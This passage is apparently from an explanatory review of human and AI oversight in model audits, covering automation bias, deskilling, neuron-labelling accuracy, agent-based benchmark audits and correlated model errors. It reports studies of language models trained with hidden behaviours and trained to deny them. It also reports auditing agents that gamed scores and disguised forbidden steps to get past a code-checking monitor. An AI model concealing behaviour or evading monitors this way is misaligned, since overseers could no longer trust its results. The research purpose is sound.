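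The results depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people beat the AI, the pair did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI beat people, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed 81% and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the software.

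*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of medical diagnosis that fits the pattern. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases and gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and if newer software outperforms its users by a wider margin, human review could reduce accuracy even more.

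These results are less discouraging for model audits than they look, because in over 95% of the pairings in the 2024 analysis, the AI answered the same question that the person then decided. In an audit, the tool finds unusual neurons and the expert decides whether they matter, which the expert is probably better at than the tool. A fixed division of labour like this may work better in general, but only three experiments in the analysis had one, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87). Vaccaro and colleagues found in *AutoAnalysis* that some division of labour was associated with better results, but they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat the finding as a question for further experiments.

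The newer analysis has other weaknesses. The comparison with the better of the two is based on 54 experiments, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 when the eight most unusual ones are excluded. The researchers manually checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies, one mostly about older kinds of AI, show effects in the same direction.

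### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In a well-known 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

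Radiologists at every level of experience did far worse on the images with wrong suggestions. But the experiment had no readings without advice, so it can't separate the harm done by a wrong suggestion from the help given by a right one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by having nine readers look at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms about harmless variations in the blood vessels. The table shows how often the mammogram readers gave the correct rating, and how often the brain-scan readers called a scan with a false alarm unremarkable.

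| Readers' experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false alarms had no visible effect on the most experienced readers of brain scans in the aneurysm study, but the most experienced readers in the mammography experiment still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. Each brain-scan figure comes from only 30 readings, so chance may explain part of the difference. Inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead in both studies.

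Sánchez objects that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The first objection is weaker for model audits, where false flags are normal. In the earlier example of a layer with ten harmful neurons, only one flag in twelve was correct. A reviewer who realises this may instead start dismissing flags out of habit, which none of these experiments tested.

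Reviewers are unlikely to work out a tool's error rate from their own experience. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked its performance across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Nobody on a ward could have noticed these error rates, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time.

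A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But if the effect carries over to audits, reviewers who see the flags before searching a whole layer of neurons would find fewer of the unflagged harmful neurons than reviewers who never see the flags.

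Wrong advice from a person may be as dangerous as wrong advice from an AI system. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases.

### Missing what is rare

Some errors come from how much evidence reviewers require before raising an alarm, rather than from trusting the software. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from their ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful items give stronger evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to pick a threshold and call everything above it harmful.

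The hit rate $H$ is the share of harmful items above the threshold, which is the same as sensitivity. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of harmless items above it, or one minus specificity. If the evidence in both groups follows bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the reviewer:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The value $d'$ measures how well the reviewer separates the groups, and $c$ gives the position of the threshold. A $c$ of zero puts the threshold halfway between the groups, and a positive $c$ means the reviewer needs strong evidence before raising an alarm.

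The best threshold depends on how common harmful items are. If a share $p$ of the items is harmful, a reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should call an item harmful only when

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{harmless})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

Suppose a reviewer with a $d'$ of 2 goes through the 108 flags from the earlier example, of which nine are correct and 99 false. With the threshold halfway between the two groups, they would uphold seven or eight of the correct flags and about 16 of the false ones, making about 17 mistakes. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible would set a much stricter threshold, at a $c$ of about 1.2, and make only about seven mistakes, but in five of these they would let a harmful neuron through.

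This reviewer dismisses most harmful items because such items are rare and the reviewer treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, not because the reviewer is careless. The threshold returns to the halfway point only if a miss counts as 11 times worse than a false alarm. An organisation that thinks missing a harmful neuron is much worse than a false alarm therefore has to tell its reviewers so.

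Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, provide data on how radiologists' thresholds shift. The study used mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish screening programme, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The programme's radiologists had originally read these images among those of the general population, where cancer is rare. Three study radiologists, who were not told that half of the women had cancer, read the images as a set, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. Two radiologists read each woman's images, and two discussed every case that either reader had flagged.

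The last two columns of the table apply the formulas above to the published counts.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The threshold moved as the theory predicts. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and unconsciously became more willing to raise an alarm. This isn't a clean test, because the study radiologists were different people from the original readers and, unlike them, didn't know about past biopsies and symptoms. That extra information probably explains why the original readers also separated the two groups better.

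Adding AI moved the radiologists' threshold for calling a case suspicious back up, towards the software's threshold, which the researchers had set to suit ordinary screening. Radiologists in one reader position changed 66 verdicts from suspicious to healthy and two from healthy to suspicious. Those in the other position changed 102 to healthy and four to suspicious. Of the women whose verdicts changed to healthy, 25 of the 66 and 32 of the 102 had cancer. After discussion, the radiologists found 23 fewer cancers with AI than without it, but they correctly cleared 71 more healthy women. Their average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

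The AI alone classified 625 of the 758 women correctly, compared with 610 for the radiologists with AI and 562 without. This is the pooled result again, in a single study: the software helped the radiologists, but the pair did slightly worse than the software alone. (Which is better for patients depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall, and the AI alone missed more cancers.)

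An audit tool can probably shift its reviewers' expectations in the same way. If a developer sets it to flag 1% of neurons, the reviewer may come to expect about 1% of neurons to be harmful, even though the developer chose that figure without knowing how many are.

### Losing the skill to check

People may also become worse at a task because software has been doing it for them. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor withdraws the camera. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. They compared the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

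The share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. Sánchez gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). Each of the 19 doctors had done over 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*.

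The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. In a published letter about it, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered another interpretation, in which people practise part of a task less once a tool reliably takes it over, and turn their attention to other parts, such as checking the folds that can hide polyps. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis and that the field now needs trials to show whether the effect is real.

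*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a trial. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after stopping. The measure here was the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
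|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is still possible.

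Skill loss is plausible but still unproven, and two differences make it hard to treat the Norwegian result as a refutation. AI hardly helped the experienced Norwegian doctors while they used it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, much of the gain from AI was in adenomas of 5 mm or less, and a loss of skill might be concentrated there too.

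A dermatologist who spends a few hours a year on audits is unlikely to lose skill through the audits themselves. But if they read most of their own patients' images with AI assistance, their judgement might gradually become less independent of the kind of model they are supposed to check.

### Noticing a shortcut nobody mentioned

The experiments so far gave people a patient's scan, whereas an auditor gets an explanation of the model, such as a heatmap or a set of example images, and has to use it to work out whether the model relies on a shortcut.

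*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested whether explanations lead people to turn down faulty models. The researchers trained some models to rely on a spurious signal and others not to, showed people explanations of both, and asked how likely they were to recommend each model. Only some participants knew what the signal was.

Among those who didn't know, none of the explanation methods led people to reject the faulty models conclusively. Among those who did know, only the users of one method, TCAV, rejected them. In TCAV, the user names a concept, and the software measures how strongly the model's answer depends on it. The result makes sense because someone who suspects that a model relies on rulers can test for rulers directly, whereas the other methods leave the user to spot the ruler in a heatmap. But someone who doesn't suspect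 anything wouldn't know which concept to test.

The researchers found a similar weakness in a method that lists the training images that most influenced a model's answer. The lists for faulty models contained more images with the signal, but users can see this only if they know which signal to count and which answers to inspect. The researchers warn that the method could create false confidence in a faulty model.

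*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods on that task. A good score would show that an explanation contains useful information, but a reviewer still has to notice it.

Reviewers of flags are better placed than the uninformed participants, because the tool has already shown them where to look. A dermatologist who sees a cluster of neurons and a page of images showing plasters doesn't have to guess that plasters might be involved. But reviewers are worse placed than the informed participants, because the tool can't show them that the feature is harmful. An auditing tool is therefore most useful when its example images make the shared feature obvious. They don't always do this, as Pahde and colleagues' brightness artefact shows.

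People may also see a suspicious feature and not mind it. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants saw explanations of the concepts an AI used to classify pictures. They didn't seem to care whether the explanation suggested that the AI used the background. Many shortcuts are in the background, such as the snow behind a husky, so this indifference would be a serious problem in an audit.

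Clear instructions might help. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) includes a task much like a reviewer's. Participants saw each visual concept as ten image patches and marked those that didn't focus on the object. The instructions explained shortcuts using the example of a model that recognises wolves by the snow around them. Such instructions work for people without special knowledge when the shortcut lies outside the object. But reviewers following them would miss a pen mark drawn on a mole, and might reject reddened skin around one, which dermatologists haven't agreed is irrelevant.

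In *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images with the help of a model that explained its estimates by comparison with typical examples. The explanations could reduce both the sonographers' trust and their accuracy if they didn't match how the sonographers made the decision. The drop in trust might be useful in an audit, where a mismatch between the model's reasons and a doctor's is worth investigating. But the sonographers' task was to estimate the age, not to judge whether the model's reasons were sound.

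None of these studies measured how often medical experts are right when they judge flagged representations in a medical model. DeGrave and colleagues' study came closest, but its dermatologists described differences between images, and there were no correct answers to check their descriptions against. The error rate of the person who makes the final decision in a medical model audit is therefore unknown.

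Reviewers' error rate might be higher than in case review, because they have less evidence to contradict the tool, or lower, because they have hours rather than seconds. Researchers could measure it fairly easily by planting artefacts in the training data, as Pahde and colleagues did. They would then give dermatologists some flags for planted artefacts and some for valid signs of disease, and count the mistakes.

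### Which remedies have worked?

Explanations are the most common remedy, with mixed results. The 2024 pooled analysis found no significant effect from explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence. *AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, but it doesn't report that they helped a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two. The findings may differ partly because explanations can also lead people away from a correct answer, as the sonographers' results suggest.

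Training doesn't remove the problem either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half could consult a language model whose advice had been altered to include serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those with the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm. Experience in the medical task itself seems more protective, judging by the mammogram and brain scan studies, which is a reason to have a senior dermatologist review flags rather than a trainee.

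Sánchez's framework for how clinicians ought to rely on AI includes recording their own judgement before seeing the tool's, but Sánchez gives no estimate of the framework's effect. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and then reassessed their ratings. Their reasons for changing a rating were fairly evenly divided: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or the reason was unclear. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

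So a first judgement doesn't stop people from deferring to the software afterwards, but it does leave a record of when they changed their minds. In an audit, the developer could compare the first and second verdicts on each flag and ask for an explanation or a further test whenever a reviewer switched to agree with the tool.

Seeded test cases are items with known answers that an organisation mixes into a reviewer's normal work. The mammography experiment and the trial with 44 physicians both used planted errors to measure people's mistakes, not to reduce them. An organisation could likewise use seeded cases to measure each reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

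Seeding might also reduce misses by making harmful items less rare. The closest measurement is from the Swedish mammography study, in which sensitivity was 20 percentage points higher and specificity 31 points lower when half of the women had cancer. The readers and their information also differed, so it is unclear how much of this came from the mix of cases. Reproducing that mix in the audit example would mean adding 90 planted harmful neurons to the 108 flags, nearly doubling the work. A handful of seeds would be enough for a rough check on a reviewer, but probably too few to shift their threshold.

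Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of work with the AI switched off as a remedy for skill loss. They also recommend separate records of how well doctors perform with and without AI. They don't report testing either proposal.

Second readers offered little protection in the Swedish study. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second didn't see the first one's verdict, yet the AI still cost them 23 cancers. The consensus discussion recovered none of these, because it considered only the cases that at least one reader had flagged. Both readers had seen the same AI output, so it could push them towards the same mistake. (The study didn't compare two readers with one, so the second reader may still have prevented some errors.)

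A second reviewer in a model audit would be more useful if they worked from different evidence, for example by examining a sample of neurons without seeing the tool's flags. The two reviewers could also recheck some items they had both called harmless, since a cancer that both readers in the Swedish study dismissed never reached the consensus discussion.

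## Can a second AI system do the reviewer's work?

People often misjudge the output of auditing tools, so a developer might give some of the reviewing to another AI model. Researchers have tried software that names neurons automatically, vision-language models (which take both images and text) that apply an expert's written description to many pictures, and language-model agents that run most of an audit. These all save a lot of human work, but in each case people still set the standard that the software applied. Different language models also seem to make many of the same mistakes, which limits how well one can check another.

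### Naming neurons automatically

Software can apply an expert's verdict on rulers to every neuron that responds to rulers only if it names the neurons correctly. Network Dissection, an early naming method, uses images in which people have outlined the objects and picks the concept whose outlines best match where the neuron is active, so it can find only concepts that somebody has outlined. Later methods use a model such as CLIP to score how well any phrase matches the images, or have a language model describe the images that activate the neuron most. One agent, MAIA, can also generate or edit images and measure how the neuron responds.

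Researchers have usually tested such labels by showing people the images that most activate a neuron and asking whether the label fits. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that a bad label can pass this test. A neuron labelled "ruler" might also respond moderately to hair, or stay inactive for most rulers. They therefore measured the correlation, over all images, between the neuron's activation and whether the named concept was present. The correlation is 1 if the label predicts the activation perfectly and 0 if it predicts nothing.

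One study took 100 random neurons from each of two ImageNet networks, labeled them with five methods, and paid crowd workers to mark which images showed the concept in each label. Marking every image would have cost about $108,000. The study reduced this to $720 by choosing 90 especially informative images for each label and correcting statistically for the workers' mistakes, which affected about 13% of the answers.

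| Method | How it produces a label | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Picks the concept that best tracks the neuron over its whole range of activation | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches the neuron to a phrase using CLIP | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language-model agent experiments with images | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Picks the image class that the neuron separates best from the others | 0.12 |
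| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model describes the most activating images | 0.12 |

Even the best method's labels account for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation (the square of 0.19). This doesn't mean that 96% of the labels are wrong, because the workers' errors also lower the scores, and many neurons respond to several things, which one word can't describe. But in an automated version of the test, allowing a weighted mix of concepts, such as some "dog" plus some "cat", raised the best method's score on one of the networks only modestly, from 0.30 to 0.35.

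The two methods that rely on large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did worse on average than the simpler CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because the two methods concentrate on the strongest activations and partly because the quality of their labels varies from one neuron to the next. This variation complicates an audit because a reviewer can't tell which labels are bad without checking them.

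Medical labels are probably harder still. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to refine its labels step by step, reports better results than earlier methods. But it names medical imaging as a likely bottleneck, because its language model and image generator must both represent the concept well. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* tests labels by generating pictures of a concept and measuring the neuron's response. This test would have the same problem if the generator couldn't produce a realistic white streak. To study ISIC skin images, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) used an image-and-text model made specifically for skin lesions.

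A small labeling error can change whether a neuron is judged spurious. The SemanticLens list counts "white spots" as spurious and "white dots" as a possible sign of cancer, so confusing the two labels puts a neuron in the wrong category.

People can still check the labels. At the crowd workers' rate, checking one label for each of the 512 neurons in a layer would cost about $370, but it would take about 92,000 judgements. That is far too many for a dermatologist looking for white streaks, though crowd workers looking for dogs could manage it.

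### Applying an expert's description to every image

In 2026, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, proposed a method that judges regions of images instead of neurons. An expert writes a short description of each diagnosis once, and a vision-language model applies it to one image after another:

1. The software selects the training images on which the network is most confident, on the assumption that networks learn shortcuts more easily than real signs of disease.
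2. It draws a heatmap for each image and divides the areas that support the network's answer into seven regions.
3. A vision-language model, the Critic, receives the image, the regions, the correct diagnosis and the expert's description. It writes an assessment of whether each region is relevant.
4. A language model, the Judge, converts this text into a yes or no for each region, guided by examples of human verdicts.
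5. The software turns the irrelevant regions into masks and trains the network further with the RRR penalty, which discourages it from using the masked pixels.

Koebler and colleagues tested this on two medical tasks, with GPT-4o as both Critic and Judge. Half of the benign skin images used for training showed a plaster, but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones did. For the second task, they added hospital tags to half of the X-rays of healthy knees and 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. On both tasks, the correction improved accuracy for the group of patients with the worst results, by 16 percentage points on the knee X-rays, and didn't reduce overall accuracy.

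This saves a lot of labour. Four short descriptions, two for each task, replaced hand-drawn masks for 1,280 images. Drawing those masks would have involved nearly 9,000 verdicts on single regions. Selecting confident predictions also helped, as 56% of the knee images chosen this way had a tag, compared with 25% of images chosen at random.

The quality of the verdicts depended heavily on the model. On the knee images, 87% of the regions that GPT-4o marked as irrelevant did contain part of a tag, compared with 100% for GPT-5 and 42% for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. These figures are positive predictive values, so they don't count the tags that a model missed.

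A hospital tag is also an easy case, because it obviously isn't part of the knee. Koebler and colleagues say the model couldn't judge which part of the knee matters for the diagnosis, and they didn't ask it to. On the skin images, the model ruled out regions that didn't cover the lesion. This removes plasters, shadows and reflections, but also reddened skin, which may matter. It would presumably keep a pen mark drawn across the lesion.

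The expert also has to be able to write the rule down. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that experts learn some patterns intuitively and may struggle to describe them.

People wrote the descriptions and supplied the example verdicts, but no one approved the masks before they were used in training. In a separate study, 18 people with a background in data science agreed with the model's choice of regions in 88% of cases. They were familiar with medical images but weren't clinicians, so their agreement is good evidence that the model picks out tags and plasters correctly, but weak evidence about anything that requires medical knowledge.

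### Agents that audit a medical benchmark

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as web search. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used agents to audit MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of whether language models can calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. The agents checked the benchmark's answer key rather than the inside of a model, but the work was divided much as it is in a model audit, with software raising the flags and physicians judging some of them.

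GPT-4 helped produce the original answers by extracting values from the notes, and scripts then used those values to calculate a score. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the script counted the same feature twice.

Ye and colleagues first had an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro examine each of the 1,047 test answers and how the benchmark had arrived at it. They ran the agent five times on every answer and flagged the answer if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error, which produced 279 flags. One physician picked seven flags in his own field and agreed with all of them, but with a sample this small, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 60%. He also read the agent's criticism before judging it, which makes automation bias more likely.

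In the next, more careful stage, five copies of a new agent, built on the same model, recalculated each score without seeing the original answer. Three of the researchers, all physicians, then recalculated 50 of the most disputed cases. Each case went to one physician, who usually saw neither the original answer nor the new agent's.

| Result of the recalculation | Cases | Cases that physicians recalculated |
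|---|---|---|
| New answer differs from the original | 286 | 50 |
| New answer matches the original | 601 | 0 |
| The five copies didn't agree on an answer | 160 | 0 |

The agents' answers matched the physicians' in 37 of the 50 cases, and the original answers matched the physicians' in 10. The physicians' answers became the final ones for all 50. When those answers revealed a systematic mistake in how the agents applied a scoring rule, Ye and colleagues also corrected other answers to the same question that no physician had seen. This uses physicians' time efficiently, because one correction can fix many answers.

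The agents were clearly better than the original answer key, but the physicians still disagreed with them in 13 of the 50 cases. Some of these disagreements may not be mistakes. Many notes cover several visits without specifying which visit the score should describe, and official rules also differ. An older American rule converts high doses of methadone to an equivalent dose of morphine by multiplying by 12, while the current one multiplies by 4.7. The study used only one physician per case, so it can't show how often two physicians would have agreed.

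The agents' corrections were imperfect but still useful for training. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small language model on the original answers and another on the agents' answers. On the 50 cases that physicians had recalculated, the first copy scored 38.4% and the second scored 51.9%.

The bigger gap in the audit is the 601 cases in which the new answer matched the original. Both answers relied on language models, so a misreading common to GPT-4 and Gemini would look like confirmation. (An appendix to the paper even treats the 160 unresolved cases as matches, although they have no new answer to compare.)

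### Agents that audit and correct language models

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and their collaborators have gone further in automating audits of language models. The faults they look for are behaviours, such as deceiving the user, so an AI agent can test for them by talking to the model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. An investigator agent then tried to find each model's behaviour, choosing and using auditing tools on its own. The researchers had planted the behaviours, so they could mark the agent's conclusions as right or wrong, much as they could test a dermatologist with planted artefacts.

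The difficulty of an audit depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models were easier to audit when they had learned it from synthetic documents than from demonstrations, and harder to audit when they were better trained to resist discovery. Success rates on planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to how well an audit would find faults that arise naturally.

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and scores the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* to test whether AI agents could correct faults as well as find them. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known faults, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Each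 agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes and received scores on several benchmarks.

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Petri, which was not used to choose the methods, showed an improvement in almost every comparison. After about six hours of searching on average, the agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults that those researchers addressed. The comparison favours the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score.

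Models also did most of the supervision. Before any method ran, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 checked its code against the rules, such as the ban on using benchmark data. After each run, another monitor searched the agents' records for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspected case and confirmed 39 among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but some had disguised a forbidden step to get it past the code check. Chen and colleagues did not report any of the 39 as the best method for its fault.

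People chose the faults, the benchmarks and the rules, and Chen and colleagues expect people to refine the most promising methods afterwards. The 2.4% counts only the cheating that Claude recognised in work done by Claude. If Claude fails to recognise some kind of cheating, both the code check and the later search could miss it. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

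This approach works only for faults that someone has already identified and can measure. Once a dermatologist has decided that the melanoma classifier shouldn't react to plasters, and someone has collected images to test it, agents could probably search for the best correction. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the agents could have made the dermatologist's decision.

Chen and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65% on Petri, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. But the agents were optimising the Petri score directly this time, so it was no longer an independent test of the result.

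### When do two systems amount to two checks?

A simple way to use a second model is to call in a person whenever the two models disagree. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) tried this with two networks that classified the 50,000 test images in ImageNet, one as the main system and the other as its critic. The networks gave different answers for 23.3% of the images. Fridman and colleagues assumed that a person would always classify these images correctly, which is optimistic.

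| Arrangement | Images with a wrong final answer |
|---|---|
| Main network alone | 25.2% |
| A person checks 23.3% of images, chosen at random | 19.3% |
| A person checks the 23.3% on which the networks disagree | 10.7% |

Disagreement between the two networks identified the images that needed human review much better than chance. But on the remaining 10.7% of images, both networks gave the same wrong answer. These shared errors made up 42% of the main network's mistakes, and even a perfect reviewer would have missed them all because only disagreement prompted a review.

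The networks shared more errors than chance would explain. The second network was wrong on 29.0% of the images. If the mistakes were unrelated, both networks would be wrong on only about 7% of images (25.2% of 29.0%), and they would rarely give the same wrong answer out of 1,000 classes. Some of the overlap may come from mislabeled images in ImageNet. Another likely cause is that both networks learned from the same images.

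Fridman and colleagues also tested the idea on the road. They paired Tesla's Autopilot with a network trained on 420 hours of Autopilot driving, and a screen warned the driver when the two steering angles differed by more than a set amount. In recorded drives, this signal predicted with about 90% accuracy whether Autopilot would be switched off, by either the driver or the car, within the next five seconds. That test used similar numbers of moments with and without a switch-off. If switch-offs are much rarer on an ordinary drive, most warnings could be false, as with flags for rare faults.

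A formula shows how much shared mistakes weaken a second check. If two checks miss harmful items at rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

For the earlier example of two checks that each miss one harmful item in ten, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Harmful items that both miss |
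|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast the answers to 568 questions. Excluding questions whose answers might have been in the training data made almost no difference. The paper gives the usual correlation among human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3.

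Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Still, if misses in an audit were as strongly correlated as these forecasting errors, adding a second model would reduce the share of missed items only from 10% to about 8%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, so a developer should choose a reviewing model that differs in both respects. The rate was also higher for more accurate models, which are the ones a developer would want as reviewers. Newer models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

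The overlap varies. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared five models on 500 everyday calculation problems, and the answer patterns of Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated with those of most of the others at only about 0.38 to 0.54. These figures describe patterns of answers rather than errors alone, so they aren't directly comparable with the forecasting result. None of these studies measured how often two models make the same mistake about a flagged neuron.

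Running several copies of one model does little to solve the problem. A majority vote among the five agents in Ye and colleagues' audit could correct an occasional error, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that all five would repeat a consistent misreading of a scoring rule. The first two stages of that audit estimated similar error rates, 26.6% and 27.3%, but both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two different models would have been.

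A second model is more useful if it was trained on different data or uses different evidence. A general vision-language model may not have learned the link between plasters and benign moles in the ISIC dataset. A model made for skin lesions is probably better at dermatology, but it may have learned the same shortcut as the classifier. A developer who needs the specialised model could still check the classifier separately by pasting plasters into images and measuring how its predictions change, which doesn't depend on a second model's output.

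Reviewers should also sample cases where the systems agree, such as the 601 matching answers in the MedCalc-Bench audit, to estimate how many errors the systems share.

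## How much human review have medicine and similar fields already given up?

Medicine has given up case review only in a few narrow tasks, and mostly for results that the software classifies as normal. Researchers in Sweden have tested breast screening with one radiologist instead of two, and in a Spanish study software cleared low-risk mammograms on its own. Systems that look for diabetic eye disease or adjust insulin doses also act without a clinician approving each result. In most of these cases, someone can later find out how often the software was wrong. This is rarely possible with model audits, so the clinical results are a weak argument for removing human reviewers from audits.

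### From two radiologists to one

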